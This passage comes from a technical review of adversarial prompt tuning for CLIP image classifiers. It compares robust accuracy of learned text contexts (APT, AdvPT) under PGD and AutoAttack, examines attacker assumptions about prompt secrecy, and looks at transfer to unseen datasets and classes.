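| Food101 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| FGVCAircraft | 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
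| SUN397 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 10.9 | 3.7 |
| DTD | 11.2 | 16.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 |
| EuroSAT | 9.3 | 8.7 | 25.5 | 4.4 |
| UCF101 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 4.0 |

On Flowers102, APT gains 11.2 points of robust accuracy and loses 2.3 points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues cite this as an attractive trade-off, and the gain is larger than the loss on eight of the eleven datasets. The exceptions are the cars, aircraft and food datasets. On StanfordCars, APT loses 7.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 4.9 points of robust accuracy, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common or harmful.

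Flowers102 is also the dataset where clean training helps robustness most, accounting for 17.6 of the 28.8 points that APT gains over the template. On ImageNet, OxfordPets and EuroSAT, clean training made the model slightly less robust than it was with the template, so APT's whole gain on those three depends on the attacks used in training.

Zhao and colleagues also ran AdvPT on the same TeCoA encoder, after matching its settings to APT's. On this encoder, training on stored embeddings had almost the same effect as training on clean images. With 16 images per class, AdvPT had 53.0% clean and 13.1% robust accuracy, compared with 54.9% and 13.3% for clean training. With all the data, it reached 58.8% and 15.3%, more accurate on clean images than APT's unified context but much less robust. These results are better evidence against stored attacks than the ER-APT comparison, in which AdvPT's clean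 accuracy had collapsed.

### The AutoAttack check

Li and colleagues also tested the contexts trained with all the data against other attacks at 4/255. CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Because AutoAttack is slow, they ran it on only 5,000 of the ImageNet test images. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

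| Prompt | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 32.98 | 10.34 | 10.02 | 8.55 |
| Unified | 54.95 | 24.76 | 22.17 | 19.69 |
| Class-specific | 59.43 | 27.05 | 24.69 | 22.47 |

Switching from PGD to AutoAttack reduces the unified context's advantage over the template from 14.4 to 11.1 points, and that of class-specific contexts from 16.7 to 13.9. Most of the average gain is therefore not due to PGD being a weak attack. The linear layer wasn't tested with AutoAttack, so its near-tie with class-specific contexts has been shown only under PGD.

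Some of the results behind the average are weak. On ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues report robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 8.2% for the unified context and 7.2% for the template. The difference is 46 images in a test set of 5,000. On StanfordCars, AutoAttack lowers the unified context's score from 8.9% to 3.9%, while on Caltech101 it lowers it only from 63.7% to 61.0%. When trained on 16 images per class instead of all the data, the unified context averages 15.7%.

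Converted to counts per 100 test images, with every dataset weighted equally, the AutoAttack results are as follows.

| Prompt | Wrong without an attack | Correct until attacked | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Unified | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Class-specific | 41 | 37 | 22 |

Even with class-specific contexts and every available training image, the model fails on 78% of images under attack, and on 92% for ImageNet and 95% for aircraft. At the smaller budget of 1/255, the best contexts still fail on 43% of images under PGD-100, and AutoAttack would probably raise that number.

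## Do learned contexts protect an ordinary CLIP encoder?

The gains in the previous section all come from an image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. For CLIP's released weights, the two founding papers seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues report that AdvPT raises robust accuracy on Flowers102 from 6.4% to 37.4%. Li and colleagues report that with these weights APT either did no better than hand-written templates or collapsed during training.

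The papers conflict mostly because they assume different attackers. APT assumes the attacker has access to the learned context, while AdvPT assumes the attacker does not. When later papers gave the attacker the context, text-only tuning left the ordinary ViT-B encoders about as easy to fool as before.

### AdvPT's reported gains

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT on eight datasets with a budget of 16/255, four times the larger budget in the APT experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent for ordinary CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 test images, one per class.

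| Dataset | Template: clean | AdvPT: clean | Template: PGD-40 | AdvPT: PGD-40 | AdvPT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.4 | 87.6 | 6.4 | 37.4 | 23.3 |
| OxfordPets | 89.1 | 91.3 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| Food101 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 14.0 | 38.8 | 4.4 |
| SUN397 | 62.6 | 70.7 | 14.7 | 35.7 | 17.6 |
| DTD | 44.4 | 67.9 | 11.1 | 39.7 | 28.9 |
| EuroSAT | 47.8 | 68.1 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 27.5 |
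| UCF101 | 66.7 | 77.0 | 9.1 | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 66.1 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 11.0 |
| Average | 66.8 | 77.0 | 13.6 | 37.0 | 17.3 |

The template scores 0.0% on every dataset under AutoAttack. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, AdvPT raises the average from 29.9% to 52.2% under PGD-40 and from 0.0% to 15.3% under AutoAttack.

The attacker in these tests knows the architecture and weights of both encoders and can change the image, but doesn't know the prompt was tuned. Not knowing about the tuning affects only AutoAttack, which needs a text for each class, since PGD-40 uses no text.

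### An attack that ignores the classes

PGD-40 attacks without text, so it can move an image's embedding a long way without bringing it closer to a wrong class, and it misses many perturbations that would fool the model. With the template on OxfordPets, accuracy is 24.4% under PGD-40 but 0.0% under AutoAttack with the same budget. A perturbation that fools the model therefore exists for practically every image, and PGD-40 fails to find one for about a quarter of them. With ViT-L/14, it fails for about half, since accuracy is 50.3% under PGD-40 and again 0.0% under AutoAttack.

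The test thus measures how well each classifier handles one fixed set of distorted images. AdvPT trained on embeddings distorted in the same way, so its advantage here is little evidence of how it would handle other distortions. Its drop in accuracy under AutoAttack suggests how large that advantage is. On OxfordPets, AdvPT falls from 41.9% under PGD-40 to 7.2% under AutoAttack with ViT-B/16, and from 68.7% to 3.3% with ViT-L/14. The larger encoder has the higher average under PGD-40 but the lower one under AutoAttack.

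Zhang and colleagues made two comparisons, one of them with CoOp, to check that the gain doesn't come merely from training on labelled images of each dataset. They report that AdvPT is much more robust than CoOp but slightly less accurate on clean images, and that this loss of accuracy is smaller on ViT-L/14. They show these results only as bar charts.

The other comparison is with a linear layer trained on the image features. The averages below cover the seven datasets other than ImageNet, with ViT-B/16.

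| Classifier | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 66.9 | 14.6 |
| Linear layer | 86.9 | 7.5 |
| AdvPT | 78.1 | 39.4 |

The linear layer is the most accurate on clean images and the least robust, so labelled data alone don't help against this attack. But this layer is a standard linear probe, trained without attacks, so the comparison can't show whether AdvPT's robustness comes from the text encoder or from the stored embeddings of attacked images. Training a linear layer on AdvPT's embedding bank would separate the two. Li and colleagues did train a linear layer on attacked images with the TeCoA encoder, and it was slightly more robust than a unified context.

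### Which prompt did AutoAttack use?

AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks need class scores, which CLIP computes by comparing the image with a text for each class. Zhang and colleagues say the attack maximizes the contrastive loss between image and text, but they don't say whether that text is the hand-written template or the learned context. The meaning of AdvPT's 17.3% depends heavily on which one they used.

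The threat model suggests that the attack was computed with the template, because an attacker who doesn't know about prompt tuning can't use the learned vectors and would naturally write an ordinary prompt. The template's score of 0.0% is consistent with this, since such an attack would match the undefended model exactly. That score alone proves little, because the undefended model would also have scored zero if the researchers had attacked each model with its own prompt.

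Stronger evidence comes from a later paper by six of AdvPT's seven authors, *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *NAP-Tuning* calls the earlier threat model "restricted" and introduces a more challenging one, in which the attacker has both encoders and the prompt, including any learned vectors. Against this attacker, AdvPT on ViT-B/16 scores 0.1% under AutoAttack at a budget of just 1/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 cannot raise a model's true robustness, because every perturbation permitted at 1/255 is still permitted. If the original AutoAttack had used the learned context, AdvPT should therefore have scored about zero at 16/255 as well. The two papers trained separate contexts, but retraining is very unlikely to explain a difference between 0.1% and 17.3%.

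The original attack therefore almost certainly used the template. The 17.3% is AdvPT's accuracy on images perturbed to fool a different classifier, which has the same encoders but different decision boundaries.

### What it is worth to the defender if the attacker lacks the prompt

Li and colleagues measured this effect directly by attacking APT's trained contexts, though on a TeCoA encoder. The table gives their full results as average robust accuracy (%) over the eleven datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255.

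| Attack prompt | Unified context | Class-specific context |
|---|---|---|
| The learned context itself | 24.76 | 27.05 |
| [CLASS] | 35.78 | 42.43 |
| a photo of a [CLASS] | 35.30 | 42.09 |
| an image of a [CLASS] | 35.37 | 42.10 |
| this is a photo of a [CLASS] | 35.26 | 42.04 |
| random letters, then [CLASS] | 37.92 | 44.17 |
| random digits, then [CLASS] | 36.58 | 43.35 |

They ran the test to check whether APT only seems robust because it spoils the gradients that an attacker computes through it. When a defence does this, attacks computed on another model do better than direct ones. Here the direct attack was the strongest by a wide margin, so APT's robustness does not come from spoiled gradients.

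The same results show how an evaluation can overstate a defence's benefit. Hand-written templates score 10.3% when the attacker uses them. APT's unified context gains 14.4 points over that baseline when attacked with its own vectors, but 25.0 points when attacked with "a photo of a". Attacking with the wrong prompt favours the defence because only the defended model then faces an attack made for text it doesn't use.

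Suppose the template gives the cat picture a cosine of 0.28 with "cat" and 0.25 with "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.22 and 0.30. The deployed model's learned text vectors give the clean picture 0.30 and 0.24. With those vectors, the same attacked picture might have cosines of 0.28 and 0.26, because part of the attack's shift in the image embedding runs parallel to the new boundary. The model still classifies the picture as "cat", so the test counts it as robust. An attacker with the learned vectors could have targeted the new boundary and changed the classification to "dog", with cosines of, for example, 0.23 and 0.29.

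The error can be larger on an ordinary encoder than on the TeCoA model, relative to the true score. Evaluating the TeCoA model with the learned vectors instead of the wrong prompt lowers its score from about 35% to 25%, so the wrong prompt overstates its robustness by two-fifths. For AdvPT on ordinary CLIP, almost all of the AutoAttack score comes from using the wrong prompt.

### APT without a robust encoder

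Li and colleagues give no figures for APT's failure on ordinary encoders and don't say how often training collapsed. They add that the visual prompt and the linear layer from their main comparison also failed to make an ordinary encoder much more robust. They attribute these failures to the small number of trainable parameters, especially for unified contexts.

The linear layer's failure makes that explanation doubtful, because a linear layer can form any classifier that a learned context could produce. The problem more likely lies in the ordinary encoder's features, which an attacker can apparently shift so far that no linear boundary separates the classes under attack.

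The training objective may explain the collapse. Suppose the refreshed attack can always make some wrong class win by 0.10 in cosine similarity. At $\tau=0.01$ that is a difference of 10 between the logits, and the loss is about 10. A context that gives all classes the same text vector assigns each of them a probability of $1/K$, so its loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{K}=\log K$$

which is 2.3 for the ten classes of EuroSAT and 6.9 for the thousand of ImageNet. Both are below 10. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the text vectors alike, and the model then loses its clean accuracy too. AdvPT avoids this because its stored embeddings don't change in response to the context, and many of them still carry information about their class.

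Li and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in visual prompting. On CIFAR-10, an earlier study applied an adversarially trained visual prompt to an ordinary ResNet-18. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 16.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 27.7%.

### Later tests with the prompt in the attacker's hands

In *Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2024) state that AdvPT "fails against dynamic attacks", meaning attacks computed afresh against the model instead of stored in advance. Three of them also co-wrote the AdvPT paper. But their experiments don't test AdvPT separately and instead use one text-only baseline, APT-T, to represent both AdvPT and APT. APT-T learns 16 context vectors from 16 images per class, using two-step PGD at 1/255.

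Under a PGD-100 attack with full access to the model, APT-T kept 3.9% robust accuracy with ViT-B/16 and 38.0% with ViT-L/14. Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16, and APT-T's accuracy under that attack was close to zero on many datasets. Its clean accuracy on ViT-B/16 was 74.4%, so training hadn't collapsed. When they increased the number of images per class from 4 to 64, APT-T's robustness hardly changed, while methods with image-side prompts generally became more robust.

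The paper has no results for an undefended model, so we can't tell from it how much APT-T gained or lost. The NAP-Tuning experiments supply those results for the two smaller encoders, using the same eleven datasets and the same budget. They also test AdvPT by name. The table shows both sets of results, all for ordinary encoders and in percent.

| Source | Encoder | Budget | Attack | Text used by the attack | Template | Text-only context |
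|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPT paper | ViT-B/16 | 16/255 | PGD-40 | none | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| AdvPT paper | ViT-B/16 | 16/255 | AutoAttack | probably the template | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| AdvPT paper | ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | PGD-40 | none | 29.9 | 52.2 |
| AdvPT paper | ViT-L/14 | 16/255 | AutoAttack | probably the template | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Luo and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | PGD-100 | the deployed prompt | not given | 3.9 |
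| Luo and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 1/255 | PGD-100 | the deployed prompt | not given | 38.0 |
| NAP-Tuning paper | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | PGD-100 | the deployed prompt | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| NAP-Tuning paper | ViT-B/16 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | the deployed prompt | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NAP-Tuning paper | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | PGD-100 | the deployed prompt | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| NAP-Tuning paper | ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | AutoAttack | the deployed prompt | 0.1 | 0.1 |

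The AdvPT paper averages over eight datasets, and the others average over eleven. On the eight shared datasets, NAP-Tuning reports ViT-B/16 accuracy under PGD-100 of 4.6% with the template and 2.5% with AdvPT, compared with 13.6% and 37.0% in the AdvPT paper. The attack in NAP-Tuning had a budget sixteen times smaller but did far more damage because it used the right text.

AdvPT is slightly less robust than the template under PGD-100 with ViT-B/16, and slightly more robust with ViT-B/32. Neither difference means much, because all four scores are between 0.0% and 0.1% under AutoAttack. Nearly all of the few images still classified correctly under PGD-100 therefore have adversarial perturbations that PGD failed to find.

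The NAP-Tuning paper's re-test is more convincing than the one in the ER-APT paper, where AdvPT's clean accuracy had dropped to 36.9%. Here AdvPT raised clean accuracy from 65.3% to 73.9% with ViT-B/16 and from 62.0% to 73.3% with ViT-B/32, so the contexts worked well on clean images. However, the NAP-Tuning paper describes its training attacks as PGD-5 at 1/255, so the AdvPT contexts it tested may not have come from a bank built at 8/255, as in the original recipe. A bank with stronger attacks might have produced a different context, but probably no context could help much when attacks already defeat the template on all but a few images in ten thousand.

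The 38.0% that Luo and colleagues measured with ViT-L/14 is the only result in the table that might show real protection from an informed attacker, but it is weak evidence. There is no score for the template, so the robustness may come from the larger encoder rather than the context. The attack's step size was also 1/255, equal to the whole budget, so a single step can move a pixel value from the middle of its allowed range to the limit. Li and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the budget. AutoAttack, which adapts its step size, would show whether the 38.0% holds up. In the AdvPT paper, it reduced ViT-L/14 from 52.2% to 15.3% even with the wrong text.

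### The image side for comparison

The same papers found that other kinds of prompt can make an ordinary encoder more robust. With ViT-B/16, Luo and colleagues measured 39.7% accuracy under PGD-100 for prompts on the image side alone and 43.8% for prompts on both sides, compared with 3.9% for text alone. Image-side prompts change how the encoder processes the pixels, so they can reduce how far an attack moves the feature. The image-side prompts here also have 147,456 parameters (sixteen vectors of 768 numbers in each of twelve layers), eighteen times as many as APT-T's context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their position.

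*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, by Zhou, Xia and colleagues, introduces FAP, which learns image prompts and computes the text prompts from them with a learned linear map. Its training loss combines accuracy on clean images with a term that keeps the model's predictions for clean and attacked images similar. The paper's main comparisons leave out text-only tuning. In the NAP-Tuning experiments with ViT-B/16, FAP's accuracy was 37.8% under PGD-100 and 16.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 4.4% and 0.1% for AdvPT.

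Zhang and colleagues' own method in the NAP-Tuning paper goes further by adding small trained networks inside both encoders to correct distorted features. It reaches 48.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. CLIP's original weights stay frozen, but the added networks change how the image encoder turns pixels into a vector.

### AdvPT combined with purification

The AdvPT paper also proposed combining a learned context with input purification, which processes an image to remove perturbations before it reaches the encoder. It tried three methods: DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator that works by removing noise), a super-resolution network, and random resizing. None of them required retraining the context. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the eight datasets, with ViT-B/16 under PGD-40 at 16/255.

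| Purification | Template | AdvPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| Super-resolution | 35.6 | 62.1 |
| DiffPure | 56.3 | 69.6 |
| Random resizing | 58.8 | 74.5 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the combined gain can exceed the sum of the separate gains. On Flowers102, super-resolution alone adds 7.4 points to the template's score and AdvPT alone adds 31.0, but together they add 54.0. This may be because AdvPT was trained on perturbations half as strong as those in the test. If purification removes part of a perturbation, the resulting embedding may be more like those in the bank.

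Much of the rest comes from better recognition of nearly clean images. With random resizing, the template scores 58.8%, or 88% of its clean accuracy. If AdvPT kept the same share of its higher clean accuracy, it would score 67.8%, so clean accuracy alone could explain about 9 of its 15.7 extra points. With DiffPure under AutoAttack, the learned context raises the average from 53.2% to 67.9%, a similar gain.

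Resizing an image undoes most of the damage, which also suggests that the attacker didn't take resizing into account. An attacker who knows about the purification can include it in the gradient computation and look for perturbations that survive it. The combined scores therefore depend on the attacker knowing about neither the purification nor the context.

### When the prompt really is secret

AdvPT's threat model could apply to a company that runs a classifier on its own server, using CLIP's public weights and a context it has trained itself. An outsider can download the same encoders and compute attacks with an ordinary template, but can't read the learned vectors. AdvPT's AutoAttack test represents this situation, and the rise in accuracy from 0.0% to 17.3% is a real benefit, even though most attacked images are still misclassified. The test used a large attack budget, and the benefit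 might be greater with a smaller one.

It is less clear whether AdvPT's training on attacked images is responsible. Any context that differs from the attacker's template shifts the decision boundaries away from the ones the attack targets, so a CoOp context trained on clean images would do the same. The AutoAttack table has no CoOp results for comparison. In Li and colleagues' test with six fixed prompts, even a mismatch between random letters and a normal phrase added about 3 points with no training.

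Against attackers who know still less, the learned context helps mainly because it raises clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPT with RAP, a black-box attack that computes perturbations on a different network, here an ordinary ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised accuracy under RAP by 9.3 points, from 50.3% to 59.6%, and clean accuracy by 10.2 points. Both models kept about three-quarters of their clean accuracy. The NAP-Tuning paper tested another black-box attack, M-Attack, at 8/255 and found a similar pattern. AdvPT averaged 31.1% and the template 25.4%, or 42% and 39% of their clean accuracy. On EuroSAT, however, AdvPT did much worse than the template, scoring 8.8% against 16.8%.

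The learned context is also hard to keep secret. AdvPT's context for ViT-B/16 takes up 64 kilobytes at four bytes per number, and any application that runs the classifier on a user's device has to include either the context or the class vectors computed from it. Even if the context never leaves the server, an attacker can use the classifier's outputs. Square Attack, for example, needs only a model's scores, but in AdvPT's evaluation it presumably queried the model with the template, not the learned context.

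An attacker who suspects prompt tuning could also train a substitute context in a few minutes, since CoOp and APT need only a few labelled images per class and the datasets in these experiments are public. Perturbations computed with the substitute might transfer to the secret context better than those computed with "a photo of a", because both contexts would be trained to separate the same classes. Neither founding paper tested such an attack, so the 17.3% may overstate how well secrecy protects against it.

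## How well do learned contexts transfer to unseen data and classes?

Researchers test transfer in three ways: on the same classes with a different kind of image (for example, sketches instead of photographs), on an entirely different dataset, and on classes from the same dataset that were left out of training. APT's unified context does slightly better than hand-written templates on new kinds of image and on other datasets, but clearly worse on held-out classes.

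### The same classes in different images

Li and colleagues trained contexts on 16 images per ImageNet class and tested them on four datasets that share some or all of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. The contexts had four vectors, the encoder had TeCoA weights, and the attack was PGD-100 at 4/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

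| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 39.9 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 7.5 | 17.4 / 7.2 | 21.5 / 5.8 | 9.2 / 1.2 |
| Visual prompt | 39.6 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 8.1 | 17.4 / 7.7 | 21.5 / 6.3 | 9.1 / 1.3 |
| Linear layer | 31.9 / 12.9 | 25.6 / 9.5 | 10.0 / 5.1 | 13.3 / 4.6 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| APT, class-specific | 37.2 / 9.5 | 28.9 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 4.8 | 15.1 / 3.6 | 7.2 / 0.6 |
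| APT, unified | 40.8 / 12.3 | 33.2 / 9.0 | 18.4 / 8.0 | 22.7 / 7.0 | 9.3 / 1.5 |

The unified context beats the template on every dataset, in both clean and robust accuracy. Its lead in robust accuracy shrinks from about 2 points on ImageNet to roughly 0.3 to 1.5 points elsewhere, mostly because all the scores are lower there. It correctly classifies about 20% more attacked images than the template does on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, and about 12% more on sketches.

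The linear layer has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are similar, but it is less robust than the template on the other three datasets. Class-specific contexts are less robust than the template on ImageNet, and the gap is larger on sketches and renditions.

Both methods fit separate parameters to each class using only 16 photographs, which show little about what a drawing of the same object looks like. The template's text vectors come from CLIP's training on captions for many kinds of picture. A unified context probably preserves more of this knowledge because its four shared vectors, with 2,048 parameters in total, can't adjust each of a thousand text vectors separately.

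APT had a lead of similar size in a second set of experiments. *Learning What Not to Learn* reports that a unified APT context with 16 vectors averaged 23.3% clean and 7.7% robust accuracy across ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, compared with 23.1% and 6.9% for the template. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that fool a standard image classifier, both are close to zero under attack. APT classifies 27 of the 7,500 images correctly (0.36%), and the template classifies 21 (0.28%).

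The two papers report very different clean accuracies for the template on ImageNet-R, 21.5% in one and 37.5% in the other. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes, and the later experiments probably gave the model only those 200 to choose from. Comparisons between methods within each paper are still fair.

AdvPT's gains on such datasets are larger, but the test was weaker. Zhang and colleagues trained AdvPT on ImageNet with ordinary CLIP weights and report the following clean and robust accuracy in percent.

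| Dataset | ViT-B/16: template | ViT-B/16: AdvPT | ViT-L/14: template | ViT-L/14: AdvPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.8 / 6.2 | 62.6 / 16.3 | 67.9 / 25.6 | 71.1 / 38.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.7 / 4.7 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 68.7 / 16.8 | 69.0 / 20.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 80.5 / 9.3 | 83.6 / 22.0 | 91.8 / 34.3 | 92.1 / 43.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.9 / 5.9 | 45.6 / 9.4 | 57.2 / 20.7 | 58.5 / 25.8 |

With ViT-B/16, AdvPT gains 13.3 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet itself. It keeps most of that gain on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, but gains only 5.4 points on ImageNet-A and 3.5 on sketches. With ViT-L/14, the gain is largest on ImageNet-V2 (12.9 points) and smallest on ImageNet-A (3.4 points).

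The attack was almost certainly the text-free PGD-40, because AutoAttack reduced the template's accuracy to 0.0% on every dataset in the same paper. So the results suggest that AdvPT also tolerates the distortions it was trained on when they appear in new kinds of image. They are not evidence that it could withstand an attacker who knows the learned context.

### Entirely different datasets

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained a single context vector on 100 images per ImageNet class and applied it unchanged to the other ten datasets in the usual benchmark. At 4/255, robust accuracy averaged 12.1%, compared with 10.3% for the hand-written templates, and clean accuracy was nearly the same (32.5% and 32.3%).

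*Learning What Not to Learn* also includes this test, but with 16 vectors and 16 images per class. Robust accuracy rose only from 10.9% to 11.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 33.0% to 31.5%. The table shows APT's change relative to the template in percentage points.

| Dataset | Li and colleagues: clean | Li and colleagues: robust | *Learning What Not to Learn*: clean | *Learning What Not to Learn*: robust |
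|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | +0.9 | +2.9 | −1.4 | +1.8 |
| OxfordPets | +3.7 | +7.6 | −2.1 | +4.9 |
| StanfordCars | +1.8 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Flowers102 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.5 | +0.1 |
| Food101 | +2.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| FGVCAircraft | +0.1 | +0.3 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| SUN397 | +0.8 | +1.5 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| DTD | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| EuroSAT | −3.4 | +2.0 | −2.6 | 0.0 |
| UCF101 | −0.7 | +1.3 | −3.3 | −0.1 |
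| Average | +0.2 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +0.9 |

These gains are small compared with those from training a unified context on the target dataset, which raised robust accuracy by about 14 points and clean accuracy by about 22. A context trained on ImageNet provides roughly an eighth of that robust gain and hardly any of the clean gain. On Flowers102, it adds 1.2 points of robust accuracy, while a context trained on flowers adds 36.

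OxfordPets accounts for 42% of the total robust gain in the first experiment and 57% in the second. Its classes are cat and dog breeds, and ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the context had already been trained on many of these classes. Caltech101, which has the second-largest gain, also shares many everyday objects with ImageNet. Without these two datasets, the average gain is 0.9 points in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second. The evidence for transfer to unfamiliar classes is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest.

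The drop in clean accuracy on EuroSAT depends on the baseline. The hand-written template, "a centered satellite photo of [CLASS]", reaches 20.3%, compared with 16.9% for the learned vector. Li and colleagues also list a TeCoA baseline without dataset-specific templates, which scores slightly lower than the learned vector, at 16.4%. The hand-written template specifies that the images are satellite photos, which a context learned on ImageNet could not capture. On Flowers102, APT is less accurate than both baselines.

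The two papers' results may differ because of the longer context, the smaller number of images, or both. Li and colleagues also varied the context length by test, using sixteen vectors for training and testing on the same dataset, four for the ImageNet variants and one for other datasets. A single context might therefore not match all three sets of scores.

The visual prompt did much worse than APT when trained on the target dataset, but it comes closer here. It raises average robust accuracy from 10.4% with TeCoA alone to 11.2%, a gain about half as large as APT's. It adds the same border to every image, regardless of the class names.

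All these results come from encoders with adversarially trained weights. For ordinary CLIP, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *TAPT* that learned prompts depend on the distribution of their training data, which limits how well they generalise. But none of the three baselines in their ImageNet transfer test tunes only text prompts. One learns image prompts, and the other two learn both image and text prompts.

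Results for image prompts are still useful for comparison. Those trained on ImageNet averaged 16.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on the ten other datasets, with ViT-B/16 and a perturbation budget of 1/255. Undefended CLIP scored at most 0.1% on any of them. Image prompts can also help with new classes because they change the features themselves.

### Held-out classes of one dataset

The base-to-new test usually splits a dataset's classes in half, into base and new classes. The context is learned from 16 images of each base class and then tested with the names of the new classes. The model chooses only among the classes of one group, so scores are generally higher than in tests on the whole dataset.

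*Learning What Not to Learn* reports APT's results for several robust encoders. The table shows average clean and robust accuracy in percent. The first two rows cover all eleven datasets, and the other rows leave out ImageNet.

| Encoder | Budget | Base: template | Base: APT | New: template | New: APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 1/255 | 54.4 / 40.1 | 71.5 / 55.3 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 44.0 / 31.7 |
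| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 4/255 | 44.5 / 14.6 | 58.6 / 27.4 | 42.2 / 16.1 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 4/255 | 49.3 / 35.5 | 76.0 / 59.9 | 54.1 / 40.0 | 44.7 / 32.5 |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 4/255 | 50.7 / 18.8 | 69.3 / 35.5 | 51.8 / 21.0 | 40.2 / 13.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 1/255, APT with ViT-B/32 and TeCoA weights gains 15.2 points of robust accuracy on base classes but loses 10.0 on new classes. At 4/255, it gains 12.8 and loses 5.2. It also loses about 12 points of clean accuracy on new classes at both budgets. Using a larger encoder or FARE weights doesn't prevent the loss.

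At 1/255, APT has lower clean and robust accuracy than the template on the new classes of all eleven datasets. The same is true at 4/255, except for robust accuracy on cars and aircraft, where neither method exceeds 3.2%.

On Flowers102 at 4/255, clean accuracy rises from 40.7% to 84.9% on base classes but falls from 38.9% to 19.7% on new classes. On EuroSAT, clean accuracy on new classes falls from 30.9% to 12.0%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes. On ImageNet's new classes, robust accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, but clean accuracy falls by 6.4 points.

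The template baseline's clean accuracy of 59.5% on the base classes of Food101 at 4/255 is probably wrong. It is far above the template's 32.2% on the new classes, and higher even than the 55.2% the template reaches on the base classes with the less heavily trained encoder at 1/255. A score of about 30% would be more plausible. That would lower the template's average on base classes by two or three points and raise APT's clean gain there by the same amount, without affecting the results on new classes.

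APT loses robust accuracy on new classes mostly because it recognises fewer clean images than the template does. At 4/255, about 38% of the new-class images that the template recognises are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 36% for APT. At 1/255, the shares are 75% and 72%. The learned context therefore makes new classes only slightly easier to attack, but the robustness it adds on base classes, where it raises the share at 4/255 from 33% to 47%, doesn't carry over.

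AutoAttack gives the same ranking. On the new classes of the ten datasets other than ImageNet, the paper reports averages of 13.2% for the template and 8.6% for APT at 4/255. These averages appear too low, because the paper's clean and PGD averages for the same ten datasets match its individual scores only if the sum was divided by eleven. Correcting the AutoAttack averages in the same way gives about 14.5% and 9.4%.

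### Why a context that suits some names may not suit others

A unified context works with any class name, but training adjusts it only for the names in the training set. Recall that a small change $\Delta v$ in the context moves the text vector of class $i$ by about $J_i\,\Delta v$. For two new classes $m$ and $n$, the difference between their text vectors, which sets the boundary between them, therefore changes by about

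$$\Delta(w_m-w_n)\approx(J_m-J_n)\,\Delta v$$

The training gradient sums only over base classes, so it includes neither $J_m$ nor $J_n$. Training chooses $\Delta v$ to improve the boundaries between base classes, and the effect of $\Delta v$ on the boundary between $m$ and $n$ depends on how the frozen text encoder responds to their names. If the encoder responds to them much as it does to the training names, as it might when all of them are dog breeds, $\Delta v$ may help. Otherwise it may turn the boundary the wrong way.

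In the earlier example on a circle, a better context moved the boundary between cats and dogs from 50° to 60°. Suppose we add lilies at 200° and roses at 240°, and the original context places their text vectors at the same angles, so the boundary between them is at 220°. If the new context moves the text vector for "lily" to 180° and the one for "rose" to 210°, the boundary moves to 195°, and the model classifies every lily as a rose, even without an attack. This error doesn't change the training loss on cats and dogs, so training doesn't prevent it.

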